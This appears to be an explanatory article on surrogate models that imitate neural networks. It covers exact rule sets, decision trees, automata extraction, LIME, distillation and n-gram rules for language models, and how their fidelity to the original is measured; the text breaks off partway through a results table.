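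A network with d hidden units converts to a tree with up to 2^d leaves. Aytekin notes that 64 units in the first layer alone can create 2^64 branches, or about 1.8 × 10^19. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves the equivalence for ReLU networks without recurrent connections and notes that finding and storing all the regions is challenging.

Small trees can be useful. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute x² for inputs between −2.5 and 2.5. Its units used a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.3 instead of turning them into zero, so the pieces are still straight. The full tree had 16 leaves, but no input could reach most of them. For instance, the tree asked whether x was below 0.32 even after establishing that it was below −1.16. Removing the impossible branches left five rules:

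| Input x | Output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

These rules make the network's faults easy to see. At x = 0.11 it outputs about −0.23, although x² is never negative. At x = 10 it outputs about 32 instead of 100, because its output continues in a straight line. Aytekin also points out that the rules, unlike x², are not symmetrical around zero.

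Simplifying a tree can remove information about the network's units. The full tree for network A tests whether x is above 0 and then whether −x is above 0, while the tree for network B tests only whether 2x is above 0. After simplification, both trees test whether x is above 0 and output x if it is and −x if it isn't. Although the method uses every weight in each network, we can no longer tell from the simplified tree which network it came from.

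It also requires units whose response is made of straight pieces. A unit with a smoothly curved response would need infinitely many branches. Aytekin suggests replacing the curve with a finite number of pieces, but the tree then only approximates the network.

### A lookup table for a language model

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Although language models usually contain smooth functions, they have a finite number of possible inputs up to any given length. A finite table can therefore list each of these inputs with the model's exact output, even if the model is not continuous.

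For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of ten tokens, the table needs 50,000^10 entries, or about 10^47. The Earth contains roughly 10^50 atoms, or about a thousand for each entry. Ten tokens is often less than a sentence. A context of 1,000 tokens would need about 10^4699 entries, far more than the 10^1500 strings in Block's imaginary conversation machine.

A table would also work for images. A pixel in an ordinary greyscale image has one of 256 values, so there are 256^784, or about 10^1888, possible images of 28 by 28 pixels. A table of all of them would be exact, and it would be smaller than the approximate grid because the grid divides brightness into 500 levels.

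### Close scores and different answers

The grid proof is about scores, but people usually care about the answer a network chooses. Suppose a digit-recognition network gives 0.500 to "3" and 0.499 to "8". A surrogate that gives 0.495 and 0.504 is within 0.01 on both scores but picks "8" instead of "3". The choice of the highest score is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the scores can switch it from one digit to another.

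If the network's top score leads the second by more than 2e, a surrogate that is accurate to within e is guaranteed to give the same answer. Greater accuracy reduces the number of inputs without this guarantee, but it can't remove them all if the network's scores vary continuously. When one image gradually changes into another that gets a different answer, the top two scores must be equal at some point along the way.

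Exact rules avoid this problem for ReLU networks. Within each region, all ten scores follow linear formulas, so the part where each digit has the highest score has flat boundaries. Dividing the regions along these boundaries gives a rule set that predicts the answer itself, with at most ten times as many rules.

Language models often choose the next token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so no rule can predict the token from the text alone. A surrogate has to predict the probabilities or take the program's random numbers as an extra input. Small errors also add up over a long text. Suppose a surrogate's probabilities are so close to the model's that, with the same random numbers, the two would choose the same token 99.9 percent of the time. They might still produce the same 1,000-token text only 37 percent of the time, since 0.999^1000 is about 0.37.

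### Rounding

Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so a real network has finitely many possible internal states if its input length is limited. Theorists now often include this limited precision in their definitions. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), every internal value of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, comes from one finite set. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) instead keeps a fixed number of decimal places and treats any number that is too large as infinite. It proves that transformers with this restriction cannot carry out every computation that a Turing machine can.

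Rounding technically breaks the continuity premise, because a rounded output moves in small jumps. A rule set still exists, since a finite machine with finitely many inputs always has a table listing the output for each input, but rounding changes what the surrogate has to imitate. A transformer uses attention to combine information from different tokens, giving more weight to some than to others. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) shows that in a long enough input the smaller weights can round to zero, so that only the tokens with the highest score count. A surrogate for the ideal formula, which has no rounding, would miss this effect.

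Rounding can make a network's output depend on the order in which numbers are added (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025, *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*). With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first. So two computers with the same weights might produce slightly different scores and, when the top two scores are close, different answers. Perfect fidelity is therefore defined only for a particular way of running the network.

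### Checking whether a surrogate is exact

Even if an exact surrogate exists, there may be no general way to recognise it. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) proves that equivalence is undecidable for recurrent networks that read a string one symbol at a time and predict the next symbol. This means that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every pair of such networks, whether both give every string the same probability.

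The proof relies on exact fractions, which can hold any amount of information. For example, a single hidden value can store a whole string in its digits. This allows a network to simulate a Turing machine, so asking whether two networks agree can amount to asking whether some program ever stops. Turing showed that no algorithm can answer the second question for all programs.

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proves a similar result about surrogates. No algorithm can decide in general whether a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, exactly matches a recurrent network, so no algorithm can always calculate the distance between them. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) gives an example in which the only letter is "a". The automaton has one state and, at every step,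 a probability of 1/2 of writing another "a" and 1/2 of stopping. The network simulates a program and behaves in the same way as the automaton unless that program halts. The automaton is therefore a perfect surrogate only if the program runs forever. If the length of the strings is limited, an algorithm can decide whether the two match, but it takes exponential time in the worst case.

According to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), finding the smallest recurrent network that is equivalent to a given one is undecidable too.

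A surrogate may still exist despite these results, and some comparisons are easy, such as proving that A and B agree. The results of Chen and colleagues also assume exact fractions and strings, both of unlimited length, which no real computer can handle. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that a recurrent network with D hidden values of k bits each is equivalent to a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. Known methods compare two automata quickly relative to their number of states, but a network with 1,000 hidden values of 16 bits each would need about 10^4816 states. The problem is therefore solvable in theory, but not in practice by this method.

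### Small transformers with enormous rule sets

Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove how much larger an equivalent rule set can be than a transformer. They study transformers that accept or reject strings, with a simplified form of attention in which each position takes information from only one other position. Their rule sets include formulas in linear temporal logic, which describe the order of symbols. For the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on, an easy-to-read formula requires that the last letter is b, that every b comes right after an a, and that every a except the first comes right after a b.

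For some transformers, the shortest such formula is exponentially longer than the transformer, and the smallest finite automaton is doubly exponentially larger. The proof starts with a small transformer that checks whether a string counts in binary from 0000 to 1111. It can be small because it only has to compare each number with the one before. With n digits instead of four, the transformer grows modestly, but the shortest string it accepts contains 2^n numbers. Bergsträßer and colleagues then arrange such lists in rows and compare each row with the previous one, which makes the shortest accepted string at least 2^(2^n) symbols long. If a finite automaton accepts any string, it accepts one no longer than its number of states, so an automaton equivalent to this transformer needs roughly 2^(2^n) states. For n = 5 that is about 4 billion, and for n = 10 it is about 10^308.

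They also prove that the gap is never larger than this, because every transformer of this type has an equivalent formula of at most exponential size and an equivalent automaton of at most doubly exponential size. Deciding whether two such transformers are equivalent is possible but takes exponential memory in the worst case.

These are worst cases, and the transformers in the proof are artificial. Bergsträßer and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether training can produce such compact transformers, and they leave the corresponding question about ordinary attention to future work. Still, the result means that no method can turn every small transformer of this type into a short formula.

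### What existence proves

The weights of a neural network that runs on a computer, together with the program that uses them, are already a finite simulation of it, whereas it takes an argument to show that one exists for a brain. The proofs about grids, regions and tables show that a simulation can also take the form of separate rules with simple conditions. But these proofs apply equally to A, to B and to an untrained network with random weights, so the existence of a rule set is no evidence about any network's mechanism.

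The size of a rule set is more informative than its existence, because most possible behaviours have no short rule set. There are 10^(10^1888) ways to assign one of the ten digits to every possible 28-by-28 image. If each character is one of 100 symbols, there are only about 10^2,000,000 texts of a million characters, so almost none of these assignments can be described exactly in a text of that length. If a short rule set predicts a network well, the network's behaviour must have a regularity that most behaviours lack, though that regularity need not reveal the mechanism.

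Size also determines whether anyone can build the rule set. At a billion runs per second, filling in the grid of 250,000 cells would take less than a millisecond, but filling in the table for ten tokens would take about 3 × 10^30 years.

All these totals include inputs that hardly anyone will ever use. Most of the 10^1888 images look like random specks, and a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits can fall into at most 60,000 of a network's regions. Aytekin suggests removing leaves that no training example reaches, if the user is willing to treat any later input that would reach them as invalid. A surrogate that only has to work for ordinary inputs might therefore be much smaller than the worst-case bounds suggest, but its fidelity would have to be measured by experiment.

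## How well do small surrogates predict real networks?

Researchers have been extracting rules from neural networks since the late 1980s. They usually measure fidelity by giving held-out examples to both the network and the surrogate and counting how often the two agree. On these ordinary inputs, surrogates far smaller than the worst-case rule sets often do well. For example, a decision tree of about ten questions can agree with a network on more than 90 percent of test cases.

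### Decision trees grown from queries

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), describe an algorithm called TREPAN that builds such trees. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm learns from a fixed set of examples, so it runs short of them near the bottom of the tree, where each branch covers only a few. TREPAN avoids this by generating new examples and using the network to label them. It works as follows:

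1. Run the network on its own training examples and record its answers, which replace the correct ones.
2. Pick the branch with the most room for improvement. Its score is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that 40 percent of inputs reach, with 10 percent disagreement, scores 0.04 and comes before one that 5 percent reach with 50 percent disagreement, which scores 0.025.
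3. Generate random inputs that would reach this branch, until there are at least 1,000 including the training examples, and label them with the network.
4. Find the yes-or-no question that best separates the network's answers. Then try adding conditions to it, to make questions such as "are at least two of these three things true?"
5. Stop dividing a branch once it is very likely that at least 95 percent of the inputs there get the same answer from the network. Stop altogether at 15 questions.

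Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks, using examples that neither the network nor the tree had learned from.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity | Questions in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Finding promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Finding protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
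| Classifying members of Congress by their votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

For protein-coding DNA, a standard algorithm trained directly on the data needed 155 questions and was slightly less accurate, at 90.3 percent. The network had evidently learned a pattern simpler than it appeared from the raw examples.

Even an unrelated tree would show some of this fidelity, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. In the voting task, which has two possible answers, a network that is right 92.2 percent of the time and an unrelated tree that is right 90.8 percent would agree on about 84 percent of cases if their errors were independent. The measured agreement is well above that, at 95.9 percent, so the tree must share many of the network's mistakes. For promoters, the same calculation gives 81 percent and the measured agreement is 85.7 percent, which is much weaker evidence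 of imitation.

Agreement can also be high because one answer is very common. A surrogate that always predicts "no" will agree 95 percent of the time with a network that predicts "no" for 95 percent of patients. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which covers networks that make predictions from tables of data, therefore uses Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so this surrogate would score 0. For a rule to count as a faithful surrogate, its average kappa over 49 datasets must be at least 0.8, its probabilities must correlate closely with the network's, and its accuracy must be within three percentage points of the network's. The rule must also keep matching the network after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule mentions. This last test can't be applied to TREPAN's trees, because they mention no components.

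TREPAN chooses one question at a time, so it can miss a better tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that solvers can now find the best possible tree of a limited size, and that they could find the most faithful one if given a network's answers instead of the correct labels. Exact surrogates are also possible for some models. In 2020, Vidal and Schiffer showed how to convert a tree ensemble, which combines the outputs of many trees, into the smallest single tree that always gives the same output. Even for these models, it is NP-hard to decide whether a given tree is equivalent to the ensemble.

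### Automata from recurrent networks

A tree suits inputs with a fixed number of features, but recurrent networks read strings of any length. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extracted finite automata from recurrent networks that accept or reject strings. They used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from a teacher that can answer two kinds of question:

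- Does this string belong to the language?
- Is this automaton correct, and if not, on which string does it go wrong?

Weiss and colleagues answer the first kind of question by running the network. The second kind is an equivalence test, which is impractical to carry out exactly, so they approximate it. They divide the network's possible hidden values into regions, starting with just one, and treat each region as a state of a second, rougher automaton. They then trace the two automata side by side until they find a conflict, and run the network on the string that produced it. If L*'s automaton is wrong, L* uses the string as a counterexample to correct it. If the rougher automaton is wrong, they split one of its regions. The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out, but agreement does not prove that either automaton matches the network.

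The method worked well on small languages. For seven standard test languages, such as the strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row, it found the correct automaton in less than two seconds each. Weiss and colleagues then trained networks on random languages whose automata need ten states. The extracted automata agreed with these networks on at least 99.8 percent of random strings, even at a length of 1,000. An older method divides the range of every hidden value into two halves, like the grid in the existence proof. For the same networks, it often produced more than 60,000 states and didn't finish within 1,000 seconds.

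How closely the surrogates matched the networks depended heavily on the choice of test strings. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognise balanced brackets among letters, as in "(a(b)c)". Each counterexample led L* to allow one more level of nesting, and within 400 seconds its automata handled eight levels and agreed with the networks on 99.98 percent of the training strings. When they searched for counterexamples among random strings instead, the automata reached only two levels for one network and three for the other, and agreement fell to 87 and 94 percent. Random strings rarely contain deep nesting, so they seldom exposed the missing levels.

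L* becomes very slow and produces large automata when a network's behaviour is complicated. Transformers also have no single hidden state that they update after each symbol, and some researchers instead extract programs from them in RASP, a language modelled on a transformer's operations.

### A simple model around one input

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains one prediction at a time rather than describing a whole network. To explain why a model calls a book review positive, LIME makes many versions of the review with random words deleted and records the model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum of a limited number of words, often ten, to these outputs, counting versions closer to the original more heavily. The result might be "start at 0.4, add 0.3 if 'gripping' is present and subtract 0.2 if 'slow' is present". For images,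 LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

A straight-line surrogate for the function |x| can be accurate or misleading, depending on the inputs used to fit it. A line fitted to inputs near 3 predicts that the output equals x, which is exact there but wrong for negative inputs. A line fitted to inputs spread evenly around 0 is flat, which suggests that x has no effect, even though the output depends only on x.

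Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on logistic regressions and decision trees, whose workings are easy to read. They trained each model to use at most ten words for any review, so the important words were known. LIME's explanations included more than 90 percent of those words on average. This figure does not measure how often the surrogate's outputs agree with the model's. The same test is harder to run on a neural network because nobody has a list of its important words.

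Local explanations can still expose a general fault. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, and 12 students suggested that the classifier might be using the snow. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 25 students suggested this. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

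### Training a second network

In distillation, the surrogate is another neural network, called the student, and the original is the teacher. The student is not necessarily any easier to understand, but it can be smaller and cheaper to run. For each input, the teacher gives a probability p_j to every class j and the student gives q_j. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−Σ p_j log q_j

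which is as small as possible when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Engineers often soften the probabilities first by dividing the networks' scores by a number called the temperature. If a teacher scores "cat" at 4 and "dog" at 2, its probabilities are 88 and 12 percent at a temperature of 1, but 62 and 38 percent at a temperature of 4. Softer probabilities give the student more information about the teacher's second choices.

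*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how closely students trained by distillation match their teachers. One experiment used LeNet-5, a small network, to classify handwritten digits. The teacher was trained on only 200 images and was about 85 percent accurate. A student of the same design, trained on the teacher's answers to several hundred thousand images, gave the same answer as the teacher on over 99 percent of test images, including most of those the teacher got wrong.

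Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. When teacher and student were both ResNet-56 networks, a larger and more modern design, they agreed on fewer than 80 percent of test images. When the teacher was a group of five such networks, the best of many training methods produced a student that agreed with it on 86 percent. Students trained on a completely different teacher often agreed with the group nearly as well, so much of the agreement came from teacher and student both being fairly accurate.

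A student with the same design as its teacher can match it perfectly, because it could have the same weights. Stanton and colleagues therefore looked to the training to explain the mismatch. One possibility was that the student had seen too few of the teacher's answers. Training on more images slightly improved agreement on the test set, but the student then had more trouble matching the teacher even on the training images. With the heaviest image distortions, agreement on the training images fell to 60 percent.

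Longer training hardly helped either. For a smaller network, ResNet-20, agreement on the training images rose from 79 percent after 300 passes through the data to 83 percent after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's weights and random ones. Agreement reached nearly 100 percent when the teacher's share was 37.5 percent, but not when it was 25 percent. They conclude that the main obstacle is optimisation, because a perfect student exists but the usual training procedure settles on a different solution unless it starts close by. A proof that a surrogate exists, even one that gives its exact size and form, therefore does not mean that training will find it.

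Low fidelity isn't always a drawback. With small distillation sets, Stanton and colleagues' ResNet-56 students were more accurate than their teacher, which would have been impossible if they had copied it exactly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) studied the same question with smaller datasets. Fidelity was again always below 100 percent, but the students that matched their teachers more closely also gained more from distillation.

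A surrogate can also match a network closely without keeping the accuracy that justified using the network. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted surrogates to networks that predict numbers and measured fidelity as R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. Some high-fidelity surrogates lost the network's advantage over simpler models, and in several cases they predicted the real data less well than a linear formula fitted directly to it. This can happen because the advantage may lie in a small part of the variation. If a straight line accounts for 95 percent of the variation in a network's predictions, the other 5 percent may be everything the network learned that a line could not express.

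### Formulas that a language model writes

TREPAN and LIME fix the form of the surrogate in advance. A language model can instead choose which inputs to try and which terms to include. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in this way to describe 32 models. Each model used 25 facts about a stroke patient, such as age and blood pressure, to predict how the patient would fare. Eight were ordinary models of four kinds, including neural networks, and the other 24 were copies, each with one flaw planted by Liu and Yang. GPT-6 Astra could run code and obtain a model's prediction for any patient it made up, but it could not see the model's internals or the patients' records.

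Each surrogate was a sum of terms, which could be multiples of an input, products of two inputs, or "hinges" such as 0.03 × max(age − 70, 0). A hinge is the same function as a ReLU unit. Liu and Yang compared the surrogates with the models on 7,686 patients who joined the stroke trial after those used for training. The mean R² was 0.976 across all the models and lowest for the neural networks, at 0.941, compared with 0.925 for a standard statistical formula of 42 terms.

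The surrogates' predictions differed from the neural networks' by an average of 0.269 in log-odds. A gap of that size changes a predicted risk of 50 percent to about 57 percent, which could matter for an individual patient. The surrogates had a median of 128 terms, which a doctor could read one at a time but probably could not keep in mind all at once.

In two extra tests, Liu and Yang let GPT-6 Astra use the weights of the two unaltered networks. Mean R² rose only from 0.947 to 0.951, so for networks of this size, access to the weights barely improved prediction over queries alone.

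GPT-6 Astra also had to list each model's problems. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, while a script written by Liu and Yang found all 24 flaws. Of GPT-6 Astra's 1,089 problem reports that a program could check, 60 percent failed the check, usually because the effect was real but too small to count, and 15 percent described something that was not in the model. A surrogate that predicts well can therefore come with a much less reliable list of the model's problems.

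A relationship found in a model may not hold in patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships in the unaltered models that doctors would not expect. Only 11 percent of them held among the later patients, compared with 6 percent of randomly chosen pairs of factors.

### N-gram rules for a language model

A language model is harder to predict because its next token can be any of tens of thousands. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) examined how far simple statistics of the training text could account for such a model's predictions. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. The oldest kind of language model counts n-grams. To predict what follows "the tired dog", it finds every place those three words occur in its training text and counts how often each word comes next.

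Nguyen extended this idea by allowing a rule to keep each recent token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. For "the tired dog", one rule looks up the whole phrase, another drops the middle word and looks up "the dog", and a third looks up "the", any word, then "dog". Each rule turns its counts into probabilities for the next token. With up to seven tokens of context, there are hundreds of rules.

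The rules were fitted to nothing but the training text, yet the choice among them depended on the transformer. For each position in a story, Nguyen ran the transformer and selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. The usual measure of distance was half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with nothing in common. An invented example shows how the selection works:

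| Source of the prediction | slept | barked | ran | Distance from the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50% | 20% | 30% | |
| "the tired dog" | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.1 |
| "the dog" | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.4 |
| "the", any word, "dog" | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.3 |

The first rule is the closest, and its top word is "slept", so Nguyen would count this as an agreement. If the transformer had given "barked" 50 percent and "slept" 20 percent, the third rule would have matched perfectly, which would also have counted as an agreement.

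The main experiment used a transformer with 160 million weights, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Nguyen compared the top predictions of the transformer and the selected rule at about 22,000 positions in 100 stories that were not in the training text. As a baseline, Nguyen tested a single "back-off" rule, which needs no selection and looks up the longest run of recent tokens, up to the limit, that occurs in the training text.

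| Tokens of context allowed | Agreement of the rule selected afterwards | Agreement of the back-off rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 54.3% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 78.0% | 56.7% |

A slightly different measure of distance raises the 78.0 percent figure to 78.9, the source of the often-repeated 79 percent. On Wikipedia articles, the selected rules agreed with a transformer of 1.4 billion weights 67.7 percent of the time, and the back-off rule did so 43.9 percent of the time.

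The 79 percent figure depends on knowing which rule to use for each prediction, and in this study the only way to identify that rule was from the transformer's own output. The figure therefore doesn't mean that someone with only the rules could predict 79 percent of the transformer's choices. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions of the predictions, not explanations, because they give no way to know in advance when or why a particular rule will apply. The back-off rule is the only surrogate in the study that works without the transformer, and its fidelity is 57 percent.

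Selecting rules afterwards can greatly raise agreement even if the rules are poor. In Nguyen's extreme example, a set with one rule for every token, each of which always predicts that token, would agree with any model 100 percent of the time. To show that the real rules are better than this, Nguyen also reports the average distance between their probabilities and the transformer's, which was 0.274 for the selected rules and 0.466 for the back-off rule. The selected rules do capture something about the transformer, but on average they put more than a quarter of the probability on the wrong tokens.

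In principle, the selection step could supply everything that the rules themselves leave out. By a rough calculation, choosing one of the 233 rules that use up to six tokens conveys as much information as nearly eight yes-or-no answers, while the transformer's average uncertainty about the next token in these stories is equivalent to only about 1.6. The true contribution is probably smaller, since many of the rules make similar predictions.

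There may be a better way than back-off to select a rule in advance, but Nguyen left that problem to future work. Nguyen trained five transformers on the same stories in different orders and found that the rules fitted best where the five made similar predictions. Comparing their predictions helps to identify where a rule is likely to work, but it requires running several transformers and doesn't identify the rule.

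Even if someone could select the best rule every time, agreement on single tokens would not guarantee agreement on sentences. If disagreements were independent, the chance of matching ten tokens in a row would be 0.79^10, or about 9 percent, for the best rule and 0.3 percent for the back-off rule. Disagreements may well cluster in difficult passages, which would make long matching stretches more common. If every disagreement fell in the same fifth of the stories, the other stories would match from beginning to end. The calculation also assumes that both predictors always continue from the same text, as they did in Nguyen's test. If each generated its own story, the first disagreement would give them different texts to continue.

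The size of the transformer made little difference to agreement. In a separate comparison, agreement was 77.9 percent for a model with 160 million weights and 78.2 percent for one with 1.4 billion, although the larger model was better at predicting the stories. Both models are tiny by the standards of 2026, and children's stories are unusually predictable. Nguyen notes that writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request takes much more than matching tokens to the training text.

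### Later surrogates for language models

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) extended this kind of analysis to 1,418 training snapshots of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They predicted the probability a model assigns to a word from three quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding words in the training text, and how similar its meaning is to that of the surrounding words. Together, these explained up to 98 percent of the variation in the models' log-probabilities.

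The 98 percent figure comes from an easier task than the 79 percent figure. Michaelov and colleagues predicted the probability a model gave to the word that actually came next in a sentence, not which word the model would rank first. A formula can correctly predict that "the" is usually far more probable than "giraffe" and still fail to predict which of two likely words the model ranks higher. The 98 percent is also the highest value among the snapshots, not an average. The study found that models match the statistics of single words first, then pairs, then longer sequences, and that larger models move further away from the statistics of shorter sequences as training continues. This suggests that the simplest formulas describe a model best early in its training.

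Some surrogates of language models are in everyday use because they make the models faster. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and keeps the ones it accepts. The large model corrects any wrong prediction, so low fidelity slows generation but does not change the quality of the text. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) compared n-gram drafts with small neural networks distilled to serve as drafts. The large models accepted far fewer of the n-gram predictions, but n-grams need so little compute that they gave competitive speed-ups. They also handled a new kind of task better than a neural draft trained on the same data.

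Researchers also study open language models as stand-ins for closed ones. But *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) finds that two models can make similar predictions and still have different attributions, which measure how much each part of the input matters.

### Beyond the test inputs

Suppose a surrogate and a network agree on all of 10,000 random test inputs. If their true rate of disagreement were p, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be (1 − p)^10,000. This is 5 percent when p is about 0.0003, so we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.03 percent. That may still be too high for some purposes, since a system that handles a million inputs a day could have up to about 300 disagreements in that time.

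More importantly, the bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Weiss and colleagues trained a recurrent network to recognise simple e-mail addresses, using an alphabet of 38 characters. Fewer than two in a million random strings end in one of the forms the addresses require, such as ".com" or ".net". An automaton that rejects every string would therefore have about a 99 percent chance of passing 10,000 random tests against a network that recognised the addresses perfectly. But it would be useless, because it would reject every real address. One of the older extraction methods that Weiss and colleagues tried on their network returned this automaton.

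More realistic tests can miss errors as well. The e-mail network correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings, half of which were genuine addresses. The ordinary definition of an e-mail address, used as a surrogate, therefore had a measured fidelity of 100 percent. By the same calculation as before, the two should disagree on less than 0.15 percent of strings like those in the test. Yet when Weiss and colleagues searched for counterexamples, they soon found that the network accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. A random search found no such error in 400 seconds. The network's behaviour was so irregular that their method could not find any small automaton to describe it.

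Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, systematically tested surrogates on unfamiliar inputs. Each surrogate was a copy of a transformer with one part simplified, so it had much more in common with the original than a tree or an automaton would. The transformers had two layers and learned to close brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the second layer has to attend to the most recent bracket that is still open, which it does by comparing lists of numbers that represent positions in the string. Friedman and colleagues compressed these lists to as few as four dimensions, keeping the directions in which the lists varied most on a sample of training strings.

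On new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, the simplified and original transformers made the same prediction nearly 100 percent of the time. When the pattern was new, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often made a different prediction. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how much the original had learned.

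A different simplification led to the opposite mistake. Friedman and colleagues replaced ordinary attention with attention to only the highest-scoring position. The resulting surrogate was faithful on every test, including one with new bracket patterns, except on strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those strings, the original was about 75 percent accurate and the surrogate was slightly more accurate. Faithfulness on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore did not guarantee faithfulness on another.

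Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in transformers trained to predict the next character in Java programs. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified model's predictions matched the original's, both in Java and in languages the transformer had not seen. The worst result came from simplifying a head that seems to help copy names from earlier in the program. Agreement on repeated words fell to 75 percent in Java and to as low as 61 percent in the unfamiliar languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby characters, and there was no clear gap for Java programs with deeper nesting.

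One explanation is that compression keeps the features that vary most in the sample, so it may discard features that vary little there but are essential on other inputs. In the bracket task, the compressed lists seemed to record whether the nesting depth was odd or even but lost some finer detail. That was enough for familiar strings, where few other open brackets could cause confusion. Friedman and colleagues expect that a sample with more varied strings would close some of the gaps, but it might not preserve features that the transformer represents weakly.

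## Do models that give the same answers work the same way inside?

Some researchers study an open language model as a surrogate for a closed one, though nobody trained it to imitate the closed model. Others build an imitation by replacing parts of a network with more readable parts that give nearly the same results. In both cases, findings about the surrogate may not be true of the original.

### Comparing eleven language models

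In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Philippe Chlenski and colleagues at Meta compared eleven models from four families: four Llama models, four Qwen models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their main test was BoolQ, which has 3,270 prompts, each with a passage and a true-or-false question about it.

They scored each answer by its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "true" divided by the probability of "false". A 95 percent probability of "true" gives log-odds of about 2.9, and negative log-odds mean "false" is more likely. They then deleted one sentence at a time from each prompt, including sentences in the instructions and the question, for a total of 27,516 deletions per model. A sentence's attribution is how far the log-odds fall when it is deleted. If they fall from 2.9 to 0.4, the attribution is 2.5.

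Chlenski and colleagues define four kinds of fidelity between two models:

- Prediction fidelity is how well their log-odds agree on the same prompts.
- Attribution fidelity is how well their attributions agree on the same sentences.
- Mechanistic fidelity is how well internal measurements agree, such as how far each deletion moves the model's final internal values.
- Cross-level fidelity is how well internal measurements of one model predict the attributions of the other.

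The usual measure is r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line formula can predict from the other's.

Across all 55 pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions, and predictions agreed better than attributions in every pair. Two Llama models with 70 billion weights each agreed most closely, with an r² of 0.956 for predictions and 0.826 for attributions. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, median attribution fidelity fell to 0.168.

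Random noise does not explain the low figure for attributions, because the slight variation in the hosted models' results between runs would still allow an r² of at least 0.913 for any pair. Some of the agreement comes from a sentence's role alone, since deleting the question tends to move every model away from its answer. To estimate this effect, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts where the models had given the same answers. An r² of 0.175 remained. The models therefore respond to the content of the sentences in similar but far from identical ways.

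### What the correct answer explains

Some of the models' agreement, as with TREPAN's decision trees, comes from both models usually being right, so it doesn't by itself show that they agree more in their answers than in how they reach them. Suppose two models give log-odds of around 5 when the answer is "true" and around −5 when it is "false", and that each model's scores also vary independently at random with a standard deviation of 2. If half the answers are "true", r² between their scores will be about 0.74 over all the questions, even though it is zero among the "true" ones alone.

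Chlenski and colleagues checked for this by separating the prompts according to the correct answer.

| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
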